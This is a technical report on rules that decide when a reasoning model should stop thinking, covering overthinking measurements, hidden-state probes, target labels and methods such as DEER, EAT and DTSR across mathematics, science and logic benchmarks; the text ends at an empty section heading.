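# Using a reasoning model's internal states to decide when it should stop thinking, and how well this works across mathematics, science and logic

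## Why reasoning models need a rule for when to stop

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Like other language models, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout of this text. The reasoning trace follows the user's prompt, and in it the model may restate the problem, try an approach, check the result and try another. A special token, the end-of-thinking marker, closes the trace, and the final response follows.

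The model normally produces this marker itself, like any other token. But the software that runs the model can also insert it early, which this report calls a forced exit, and the model then responds based on what it has written so far. It may still continue reasoning in that response. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found signs of continued reasoning, such as "wait" and "hmm", in nearly half of the responses that Qwen3.5-4B gave after early forced exits, but in almost none of those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

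Training does little to encourage short reasoning. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, DeepSeek trained its models on mathematics and code problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With this reward, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens scores the same as one after 500.

### Reasoning past the answer

Researchers say a model is overthinking when it keeps reasoning after further reasoning has stopped helping. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early, much-cited example in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. In later ones, the model checked the sum by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals.

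Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured overthinking on 963 questions in mathematics, science and code. Each of six models wrote 16 reasoning traces per question. The researchers cut every trace at intervals of roughly 256 tokens, made the model stop thinking at each cut and sampled 16 answers there. They then found the earliest cut at which the share of correct answers peaked. On average, 64.3% of the trace came after that cut, and letting the trace run to its end lowered accuracy by 9.03 percentage points compared with stopping there.

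Both numbers are probably too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true value at that cut. With four answers per cut instead of 16, the expected surplus was 74.7%, and it was still falling at 16. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) counted reasoning as surplus after the first step at which the model would already give its eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after that step. The two groups disagree about what counts as enough reasoning, but a large part of the trace is surplus by either definition.

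Surplus reasoning is sometimes merely wasteful and sometimes harmful. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by checking whether a trace that once supported the correct answer still does at its end. A larger surplus doesn't necessarily do more harm. Guan and colleagues found the largest surplus (78.8%) on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but accuracy there fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, the surplus was smaller (61.4%) and accuracy fell by 16.98 points. Lucky guesses among a few answer options may inflate the GPQA-Diamond loss, but in models that reason about images, Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking about twice as often on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones.

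### From a fixed limit to a stopping rule

The simplest remedy is a static budget, which sets the same maximum number of reasoning tokens for every question. When the model reaches the limit, software inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model has to answer.

No single reasoning length suits every question. Yang and colleagues took longer traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and kept only the first 20% of the reasoning. On MATH-500, 60.8% of the originally correct answers remained correct, compared with 35.1% on GPQA-Diamond. The right length also varies between traces on the same question. Guan and colleagues found that the share of unnecessary reasoning differed by about 20 percentage points, on average, between two traces by the same model on the same question.

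In the same data, a token cap chosen separately for each question matched the accuracy of full reasoning with 35.0% of the usual token budget. Choosing the cut separately for each trace required only 14.2%. Both results relied on hindsight about which cuts gave correct answers. No working method has that hindsight, so these figures are the limit of what stopping could achieve on those traces.

A stopping rule tries to approach that limit without seeing the correct answer. It has three parts:

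- **Checkpoints** are the places in the trace where the rule considers stopping, such as paragraph breaks or words like "Wait" that often begin a new line of thought.
- **The signal** is a number computed at each checkpoint that should rise as the reasoning becomes sufficient.
- **The threshold** is the value at which the rule forces an exit.

Lowering the threshold for stopping saves more tokens but also cuts off more traces that still needed more reasoning. Some stopping rules get their signal by interrupting the model and asking for an answer, while others read it from the model's internal activations.

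### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a vector of typically thousands of numbers that represents the token in the context of everything before it. The last layer's hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token, but it can also carry other information, including information that never appears in the text.

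A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to extract such information. To build one, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, collected traces on problems with known answers. They split each trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check", merging chunks until each contained an intermediate answer. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted these answers and labelled them right or wrong. The researchers then trained the probe to predict each answer's label from the reasoning model's last-layer hidden state at the final token of the chunk.

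The probe had at most two layers, and in many cases the search for the best design settled on a single linear one. A probe of that kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w a vector of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the intermediate answer is correct. Since the model computes h anyway, the probe adds very little work. It does require access to the model's internals, which is why these studies use models with openly available weights.

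Adding a threshold turns this probe into a stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on finished traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500, stopping at the first chunk whose p exceeded the threshold and scoring the intermediate answer there. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of tokens, with accuracy at 88.2% against 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. A simpler rule, which stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers, reached roughly 82.5% accuracy, while the probe reached 87.4% using the same number of tokens. The test scored answers already in the traces, so it doesn't show how well the model would have answered if interrupted.

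The literature uses "probing" for two unrelated procedures. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean training a classifier on hidden states. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean inserting a phrase such as "Final Answer is" into an unfinished trace to see what the model answers. Min and colleagues use it both ways in a single paper. In this report, a probe is always the trained classifier or regressor, an answer prompt is the inserted phrase, and a trial answer is the model's response to that phrase.

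### The benchmarks

Claims that a method works generally depend on which problems the researchers tested. The same few public question sets recur across these papers. The sizes below come from Nguyen and colleagues, except that HumanEval's comes from Yang, Si and colleagues and KnowLogic's comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | Free text, usually a number |
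| MATH-500 | High-school competition mathematics | 500 | Free text, a number or expression |
| AIME | Harder invitational competition | 30 per year | Free text, a whole number |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate physics, chemistry and biology | 198 | Multiple choice |
| KnowLogic | Synthetic logic and commonsense puzzles | About 5,400 | Multiple choice |
| MMLU-Pro | Mixed academic subjects | 2,406 (a subset) | Multiple choice |
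| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 164 | Code, checked by tests |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 1,055 (v6 Lite) | Code, checked by tests |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 817 | Multiple choice |
| HaluEval | Detecting invented content | 4,507 (general set) | Yes or no |

The test sets differ greatly in how much reasoning they require. When Guan and colleagues removed the entire reasoning trace, their six models' average score fell from 94.6% to 69.1% on MATH-500 and from 67.2% to 13.1% on AIME. A rule that stops far too early can therefore score fairly well on MATH-500 and still fail badly on AIME. Small differences on a 30-question AIME set mean little, because each question is worth 3.3 points.

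Benchmark labels can also mislead. In SpecExit, Yang and colleagues classify ARC-Challenge as "logic", but it consists of multiple-choice questions on grade-school science, so good results on it are evidence about easy science. KnowLogic is a better test of logic, but Zhang and colleagues kept only the questions with a single correct option and set most of those aside for training, which left roughly 250 to 320 for testing, depending on the model.

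### Two ways to grade a signal

Papers on probes usually report two numbers, which measure different things.

The first is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a signal scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three correct intermediate answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones at 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible correct-wrong pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

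AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but a rule with a threshold of 0.5 would then never stop. The second number, the expected calibration error (ECE), addresses this by measuring how far a probe's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of positive cases in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

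Suppose a probe gives 60 answers a probability of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are correct. It gives another 40 a probability of 0.3, and 14 of them (35%) are correct. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so weighting them by each group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This understates the miscalibration that affects a rule with a threshold of 0.85, because the rule acts only on the first group, where 20% of answers are wrong and the probe's probability implies 10%.

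A probe can also have a low ECE without being useful. If it assigned 0.62 to all 100 answers, 62 of which are correct, its ECE would be zero, but its AUC would be 0.5 because correct and incorrect answers would get the same score.

### The argument for reading hidden states

Yang and colleagues open SpecExit with a case against answer prompts and in favour of hidden states. Part of it concerns speed: generating trial answers takes time, which can cancel the gain from a shorter trace. The other part concerns generality, and it amounts to an argument with four premises:

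1. Answer prompts are tied to the task. A phrase that draws a short answer from a mathematics trace may fail on another kind of problem.
2. Hidden states encode whether the reasoning so far is sufficient.
3. The encoding is shared across domains, so a probe trained on mathematics also works on science or logic.
4. Thresholds carry over. A threshold set on one kind of problem keeps its error rate on another.

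If all four premises hold, one probe with one threshold can decide when to stop on any kind of problem. SpecExit states the first two explicitly. To illustrate the first, it notes that the phrase "Final Answer is" works in mathematics but fails in coding, where the model keeps generating extra tokens. For the second, it reports a preliminary experiment in which a small network trained on hidden states tracks the model's progress through a MATH-500 problem. A general-purpose rule also needs the third and fourth premises, and neither follows from the second. A model could represent "enough reasoning" in one way for algebra and in another for chemistry.

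The third and fourth premises both concern transfer, the use of a probe or threshold on a kind of problem it was not trained or set on, but one can hold without the other. A probe might rank chemistry traces as accurately as algebra traces, with the same AUC, but give the chemistry traces higher scores overall. A threshold set on algebra would then stop the model too early. Whoever ran the model would need a new batch of chemistry problems with known answers to reset the threshold, and would have to repeat this for every further domain.

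## What counts as enough reasoning

To test whether hidden states encode sufficient reasoning, researchers need a definition of "sufficient", and they have used at least six. These definitions agree when the model works out the correct answer once and keeps it, but differ when it fails, changes its answer or guesses.

### Six targets

A target is the quantity that a signal should predict. In the table, a(t) is the trial answer after t tokens of reasoning, a(T) is the answer after the complete trace of T tokens, and a\* is the correct answer. N, the number of tokens the model needed, is the smallest t at which a(t) equals a(T).

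| Target | Value after t tokens | What the label requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 1 if a(t) = a\*, otherwise 0 | The correct answer |
| Same as full reasoning | 1 if a(t) = a(T), otherwise 0 | The model's own final answer |
| First arrival | 1 once the text has derived the final answer, 0 before | The model's own final answer |
| Progress | t/N, up to a maximum of 1 | The model's own final answer |
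| Tokens still needed | N − t, down to a minimum of 0 | The model's own final answer |
| Safe to stop | 0 if a(T) = a\* but a(t) ≠ a\*, otherwise 1 | The correct answer |

Labels that need only the model's own final answer are much easier to collect, because a company could produce them from its users' questions without an answer key. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, give this as one reason to prefer "same as full reasoning" to "correct now", and trained a linear probe for each. While the model is still reasoning, neither its final answer nor the correct answer is available, so a stopping rule can only predict these labels.

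*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) defines "first arrival" as the earliest point at which the steps in the trace yield the model's final answer. The definition uses the model's answer because the correct one may never appear in the trace. First arrival depends on what the model has written, while the other targets depend on what it would answer if interrupted.

SpecExit uses both "progress" and "tokens still needed" as signals. Yang and colleagues look for the earliest paragraph after which a forced exit works, but their wording varies. In one sentence the exit must reproduce the original answer, and in another it must give the correct answer. These requirements are the same only if the original answer was correct. The paper also defines the remaining length as the distance from the start of the trace to the earliest valid exit. Read literally, that is N, which stays constant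 as the model reasons. The table uses the countdown N − t instead.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) defines the "safe to stop" label. The label is 0 if full reasoning answers a question correctly and the stopping rule does not, and 1 otherwise. The lost-correct risk is the fraction of all questions labelled 0.

Some researchers also require the answer to stay the same from then on. In *Settle* (2026), Brown, Fu and Russell call an answer stable at checkpoint j if

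yⱼ = E(aⱼ, a(T)) × E(aⱼ₊₁, a(T)) × … × E(a_K, a(T)) = 1,

where K is the last checkpoint and E is 1 for two equivalent answers and 0 otherwise. A single later disagreement makes the product zero, even if the answer at checkpoint j matches the final one.

### One trace under every definition

Dong and colleagues recorded Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a question about ages. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the model has to find Allen's age in ten years. Allen is now 99 (11/18 of 162), so the correct answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens and answered correctly. Dong and colleagues also recorded its trial answers at seven points in the reasoning.

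| Tokens | Trial answer | Correct now | Same as full reasoning | Safe to stop | Progress | Tokens still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | No | No | No | 0% | 512 |
| 128 | 99 | No | No | No | 25% | 384 |
| 256 | 112 | No | No | No | 50% | 256 |
| 384 | 119 | No | No | No | 75% | 128 |
| 512 | 109 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| 768 | 109 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| 1,024 | 109 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 0 |

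The three yes-or-no targets all change at 512 tokens, and the answer is stable from that point on. The progress figures are approximate because there was no trial answer between 384 and 512 tokens. N could be anywhere from 385 to 512, so progress at 256 tokens is between 50% and 66%. First arrival probably falls in the same interval, but confirming this would require reading the trace, since a model can sometimes give an answer before it has written out the derivation.

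The first two trial answers are both 99, which is wrong. This is Allen's present age, which suggests that the model had skipped the final step of adding ten. A rule that exits when two successive trial answers match would stop at 128 tokens and return 99. A rule that requires three matching answers in a row would return the right answer, but only at 1,024 tokens. By then the seven trial answers would have added about 33 tokens, for a total of 1,057, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning and its answer. A single forced exit at 512 tokens would have used 517.

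The target "same as full reasoning" requires the model's current answer to match the one it would give after reasoning in full. The model has not yet given that answer, so agreement with its earlier answers is only a signal that the target has been met.

### Questions the model never solves

Suppose the trial answers are 12, 15, 15 and 15, and the correct answer is 20. "Correct now" is 0 throughout, so a perfect predictor of it would let the model reason to the end and still get the question wrong. "Same as full reasoning" becomes 1 at the second trial answer, when the model first gives its final answer of 15. "Safe to stop" is 1 from the first token, because full reasoning gets the question wrong anyway, so stopping early can't make the result worse.

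Dong and colleagues collected trial answers from four models at up to 14 checkpoints per reasoning trace. On MMLU-Pro, 12% to 28% of questions, depending on the model, were never answered correctly at any checkpoint or at the end. On GSM8K, the share was under 3% for the two Qwen3 models.

Brown and colleagues argue that a model should stop once it has settled on a wrong answer, since the rest of the trace uses tokens without correcting it. Wu and colleagues found another problem with "correct now": their probe for it was overconfident on a test set that included questions the model couldn't solve. The probe for "same as full reasoning" generalised better to other benchmarks, even though it was trained without correct answers.

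The "safe to stop" label treats reasoning that will never reach the right answer the same as reasoning that has already reached it, so a probe that predicts the label well may partly be detecting questions that are too hard for the model. The label also depends on one sampled trace, so if a model solves a question in half of its attempts, it is a matter of chance whether an early wrong answer counts as a loss.

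### Correct answers that the model abandons

Now suppose the trial answers are 12, 20, 15 and 15, and 20 is again correct. "Correct now" is 1 only at the second point, where stopping would give a better result than full reasoning. "Same as full reasoning" is 0 there and becomes 1 only after the model has switched to the wrong answer, so stopping when a perfect predictor of this label outputs 1 would mean stopping after the mistake. First arrival also marks the point where the model derives 15.

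"Safe to stop" is 1 at all four points, so the label doesn't distinguish an exit that returns 20 from one that returns 15. The lost-correct risk has the same blind spot, since it counts the questions a rule loses but not those it rescues. Accuracy counts both:

accuracy of full reasoning − accuracy of the rule = lost-correct risk − share of questions rescued.

The change in accuracy depends only on questions that either early stopping or full reasoning gets right, but not both. Accuracy therefore can't fall by more than the lost-correct risk, and it rises if early stopping rescues more questions than it loses. On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, Dong and colleagues' static budget lost 1.0% of the questions, yet accuracy rose from 63.0% to 63.7%, so the budget must have rescued about 1.7% that full reasoning got wrong.

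Sometimes the model returns to an answer it abandoned. Brown and colleagues show a trace from Qwen3-4B on a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. The trial answer is 107 at 1,235 tokens, later changes to 106, and is 107 again from 1,573 tokens onwards. Stopping at 1,235 tokens would have given the correct answer, and the same one as full reasoning, but the answer wasn't stable yet. Waiting until it was stable would have taken another 338 tokens.

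Stability may still be a better training label. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to write its own end-of-thinking marker at labelled points. The model scored 94.03% on MATH-500 with 2,406 tokens per question when the labels required the answer to be correct and stay correct, and 93.12% with 2,312 tokens when they required only a correct current answer. The ranking varied when they halved the limit on response length to 8,192 tokens, so the advantage is uncertain.

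The stability label is also sensitive to noise. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, asked Qwen3 models for a trial answer after every sentence. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer briefly flipped roughly three times per trace, changing for at most three sentences and then changing back. One such flip near the end makes almost the whole trace count as unstable. Datta and colleagues therefore accept a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences.

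### Lucky guesses

With four answer options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If a correct guess also matches the model's eventual answer, then "correct now", "same as full reasoning" and "safe to stop" are all 1 before the model has done any reasoning, progress is already complete, and the number of tokens still needed is zero. First arrival is the only one of the six targets that requires the model to have derived anything.

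Datta and colleagues found that on about half of their multiple-choice questions, the trial answer given without reasoning never changed. Luck can't explain all of this, since blind guesses among four options would match the final answer only about 25% of the time. The model can often give the right answer, or at least favor it, before it starts reasoning. How often this happens depends on the benchmark. In Dong and colleagues' results, the two Qwen3 models had a correct answer both before any reasoning and at the end on 44% and 52% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 26% and 35% of MATH-500 questions.

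Guesses also limit how well a probe can perform. If the model is truly guessing, nothing in its hidden state separates lucky guesses from unlucky ones, yet they get different "correct now" labels. Even an ideal probe would have an AUC of 0.5 on those points. A low AUC early in multiple-choice traces may therefore be due to the labels as much as to the hidden states.

### Two versions of the final answer

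Every target except "correct now" depends on the answer the model gives after full reasoning, which researchers obtain in different ways. Dong and colleagues use the same answer prompt at the end of the trace as at earlier points, so early and final answers differ only in how much reasoning precedes them. The alternative is to take the answer from the response the model writes without an answer prompt.

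For Qwen3 models, prompting for an answer at the end of the reasoning trace instead of letting the model write its response changes accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. It makes a large difference for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On GSM8K, these models end their traces after fewer than 200 tokens on average and work out the solution in the response. The answer prompt skips that work, which lowers accuracy by 6.0 points for the Qwen model and 13.0 points for the Llama model.

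The choice of reference can reverse which method saves more tokens. Dong and colleagues compared a static budget with a learned stopping rule, using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K. With the prompted answer as the reference, the static budget saved 16.5% of tokens and the learned rule saved 8.2%. With the model's own response as the reference, the static budget saved 9.4% and the learned rule saved 19.6%.

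### How much the label matters in practice

The choice of label matters little if the model nearly always reaches the right answer. Brown and colleagues compared labels based on the model's own final answer with labels based on the correct answer. The two differed at only 689 of 40,000 points, and the resulting models scored 94.38% and 93.96% on MATH-500 with nearly the same number of tokens.

Dong and colleagues ran a similar comparison where failures were more common. Their classifier is a logistic regression on eight features, including the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in its trial answer and how often that answer has recurred. They trained it once to predict "correct now" and once to predict "safe to stop". In both cases they set the threshold to keep the lost-correct risk below 5%, then measured the tokens saved relative to full reasoning. The classifier doesn't use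 hidden states, so this comparison of the labels can't establish what a probe can detect.

The table orders the 15 combinations of benchmark and model by how often full reasoning fails. One of the benchmarks is AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics word problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Full reasoning wrong | Saving, "correct now" | Saving, "safe to stop" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
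| MMLU-Pro | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41% | 12.1% | 19.8% | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40% | 7.6% | 23.9% | +16.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 38% | 12.0% | 11.0% | −1.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 37% | 3.6% | 19.2% | +15.6 |
| GSM8K | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27% | 22.3% | 14.9% | −7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 19.9% | 26.0% | +6.1 |
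| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 18% | 18.5% | 19.2% | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 3.5% | 8.2% | +4.7 |
| MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12% | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.6 |
| AQuA | Qwen3-8B | 10% | 28.0% | 29.1% | +1.1 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 8% | 21.6% | 25.2% | +3.6 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 6% | 23.9% | 28.7% | +4.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 4% | 36.0% | 45.7% | +9.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 3% | 44.2% | 50.6% | +6.4 |

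On average, the classifier saved 22.7% of tokens with the "safe to stop" label and 18.2% with the "correct now" label. The average advantage of "safe to stop" was almost ten percentage points in the four settings where full reasoning failed on more than 35% of questions, and under three points in the other 11.

This happens because the labels disagree only when the trial answer and the answer from full reasoning are both wrong. In those cases, a classifier trained on "correct now" learns to continue, although continuing won't help, while one trained on "safe to stop" learns to stop. The more questions the model fails, the more such cases there are. On MMLU-Pro with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the savings differ by 16.3 points, and questions that full reasoning got wrong account for 11.4 of them.

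But the failure rate does not reliably predict the gain in any single setting. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, full reasoning failed on only 4% of questions, yet "safe to stop" still saved 9.7 points more, mostly on questions the model answered correctly. This is probably because failed questions have long traces. The static budget saved 7.9% of all tokens on that 4% of questions, so their traces must be at least about twice the average length. Under "correct now", these traces would train the classifier to continue when reasoning is long, which would also delay exits on long traces that end correctly.

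The "correct now" label saved more in three settings. Two of the differences are small, at 0.6 points on MATH-500 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1.0 on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-8B, where the researchers had only 99 questions for setting the threshold. The third is 7.4 points, on MATH-500 with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Dong and colleagues don't explain it. Almost all of that difference comes from questions that full reasoning answered correctly, so it can't be a direct result of how readily the classifier stops reasoning early on hopeless questions.

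## Rules that ask for a trial answer depend on the task

Most stopping rules for reasoning models interrupt the model, usually to get a trial answer. The first premise in the argument for hidden states is that this ties the rules to particular tasks. The premise fits some of the main designs better than others, because they insert different text and read different things from the model's reply.

### Confidence in a trial answer

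Many later papers use DEER (Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning), a rule by Yang and colleagues, as a baseline. It works in four steps:

1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait".
2. The software replaces that word with an answer prompt, and the model gives a trial answer.
3. The software computes the model's confidence in the trial answer.
4. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the software forces an exit. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and the model goes on reasoning.

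In the first version of DEER, from April 2025, the confidence in a trial answer of n tokens is

C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where pᵢ is the probability of the model's most likely token at position i. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, describe DEER with a geometric mean instead, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which drops further when a single token is uncertain. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30, the first formula gives 0.76 and the second 0.66. Nguyen and colleagues also use the geometric mean, with a threshold of 0.95.

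In the first results, DEER shortened the output of four R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by 43–54% on MATH-500 and by 33–41% on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, in one case by 10.6 points. On two programming benchmarks, the average output was 64.9% shorter and accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from a weak baseline. In these experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model with full reasoning averaged 3,453 tokens on GPQA-Diamond and got 24.8% of the questions right. Tan and colleagues measured 8,447 tokens and 47.5% for the same model. A low limit on output length would explain the difference. Full reasoning would then often have been cut off before it reached an answer, and any rule that stopped earlier would have looked better.

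Confidence also becomes less informative as the trace gets longer. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found that it tends to rise even in traces that end in a wrong answer, so correct and incorrect traces are easier to tell apart early. Incorrect traces in their experiments were also longer, averaging more than 25,000 tokens compared with about 12,000 for correct ones. DEER can't shorten a wrong trace if the model stays unsure throughout.

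Their own rule, CoDE-Stop, therefore adds a second reason to stop. It counts a checkpoint as unstable if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55,

where cᵢ is the confidence at checkpoint i. The left-hand side is the confidence the next checkpoint would have if the latest change repeated itself. The rule adds up the unstable checkpoints, giving more weight to early ones, and stops when the total reaches a limit. CoDE-Stop used 25–50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, including the tokens in its trial answers. But Hosseini and colleagues set the limit on 40 competition mathematics problems and then rescaled it for every benchmark by the average length of its traces. A new task would need sample traces for this step, though not correct answers.

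### Agreement between trial answers

Other rules stop the model when its trial answer stops changing, regardless of confidence. Dynasor, which Fu and colleagues introduced, prompts the model for a trial answer at regular intervals, such as every 32, 64 or 128 tokens. Tan and colleagues quote the prompt: "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem, Final Answer:". Dynasor ends the reasoning once the answers agree over several intervals. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the interval is 128 tokens and four of the last five answers must agree.

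Answer convergence, a rule by Liu and Wang, stops the reasoning only after several trial answers in a row match. Dong and colleagues cite Liu and Wang's finding that, on mathematics benchmarks, trial answers typically stop changing after about 60% of the reasoning steps.

Nguyen and colleagues required ten matching trial answers in a row, 128 tokens apart, so the model has to reason for another 1,152 tokens after the first of them. Dong and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B's traces on GSM8K average only 932 tokens. Requiring ten matches, which suits long competition problems, would therefore save almost no tokens on short problems like these.

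Dong and colleagues also compared agreement with a static budget, using their own implementation and limiting both to a lost-correct risk of 5%. Agreement saved fewer tokens than the static budget in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where agreement saved 8.8% and the static budget saved 4.7%.

### Entropy after the end-of-thinking marker

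Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, do without a trial answer. At each paragraph break, the software temporarily appends the end-of-thinking marker and reads the model's probabilities for the single token that would come next. EAT (Entropy After ‹/Think›) is the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. H is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 if it is split evenly between two.

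H usually starts high, falls and levels off at about the point where accuracy stops improving. The rule looks for this levelling off by updating a running mean M and a running variance V at every paragraph:

M ← (1 − α)M + αH

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

With α at about 0.2, V reflects roughly the last five paragraphs. The rule ends the model's thinking when V, corrected for its starting value of zero, falls below a threshold. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the rule saved 12–22% of tokens without reducing accuracy.

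Computing H takes about as long as generating one extra token, and a different model can compute it by reading the same text. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model should stop thinking. They used a local 4-billion-parameter model to do the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose internals are not public.

EAT is the best counterexample to the first premise, because it inserts no words about the task. But it still depends on how the model begins its response. If responses to some kind of question always opened with the same token, H would be close to zero from the start, and the rule would end the model's thinking almost immediately. Wang and colleagues suggest reasons why one token can be so informative but have no rigorous proof. Their tests included both multiple-choice and open-ended versions of GPQA-Diamond.

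### Asking whether the reasoning is sufficient

A fourth approach is to ask the model whether it has reasoned enough. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Thinking Enough?* that trial answers suit only tasks with short answers in a fixed format. Their rule, DTSR (Dynamic Thought Sufficiency in Reasoning), triggers a check when the model writes a phrase such as "But let me check" and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check. The software then shows the model the question and the trace so far, and asks it to score how sufficient the reasoning is from 0 to 100.

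The main experiments used a threshold of 100. The published algorithm stops only when the score is above the threshold, but scores cannot exceed 100, so the rule presumably stops when the score is exactly 100.

DTSR uses a score, which has the same form on every task, so it avoids the problem of long answers. On LiveCodeBench, it more than halved the output of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with little loss of accuracy. But the rule still depends on a written prompt and on how the model uses the scale. Nguyen and colleagues tested a variant with a threshold of 80 and a minimum gap of 128 tokens.

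### The same rules in mathematics and science

Xiang and colleagues ran DEER and DTSR on three Qwen3 models. The table gives the tokens saved compared with full reasoning and, in brackets, the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | DEER | DTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 56% (−0.9) | 48% (−0.9) |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 46% (−0.9) | 49% (0.0) |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 43% (−1.1) | 50% (−0.6) |
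| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 50% (−1.0) | 53% (−0.4) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-14B | 42% (−1.0) | 50% (−0.4) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 36% (−0.8) | 41% (+0.2) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 6% (−3.0) | 10% (−0.5) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-14B | 5% (−3.1) | 21% (+0.5) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 7% (−1.0) | 18% (+1.0) |

DEER saved 36–56% of tokens in mathematics but only 5–7% on the graduate science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The science questions require more reasoning, but this explains only part of the difference, since Guan and colleagues found that most of the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond was unnecessary. The changes in accuracy are less certain than the token savings, because one percentage point on GPQA-Diamond is only about two questions.

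Dong and colleagues found a similar split with their learned stopping rule, the eight-feature classifier. Removing the two features that measure confidence in the trial answer reduced the saving by an average of 9.7 points on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, removing them increased the saving for all four models. A signal that helps in mathematics can therefore make a rule worse on other questions, even when the answer prompt works as intended.

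### Programs and single letters

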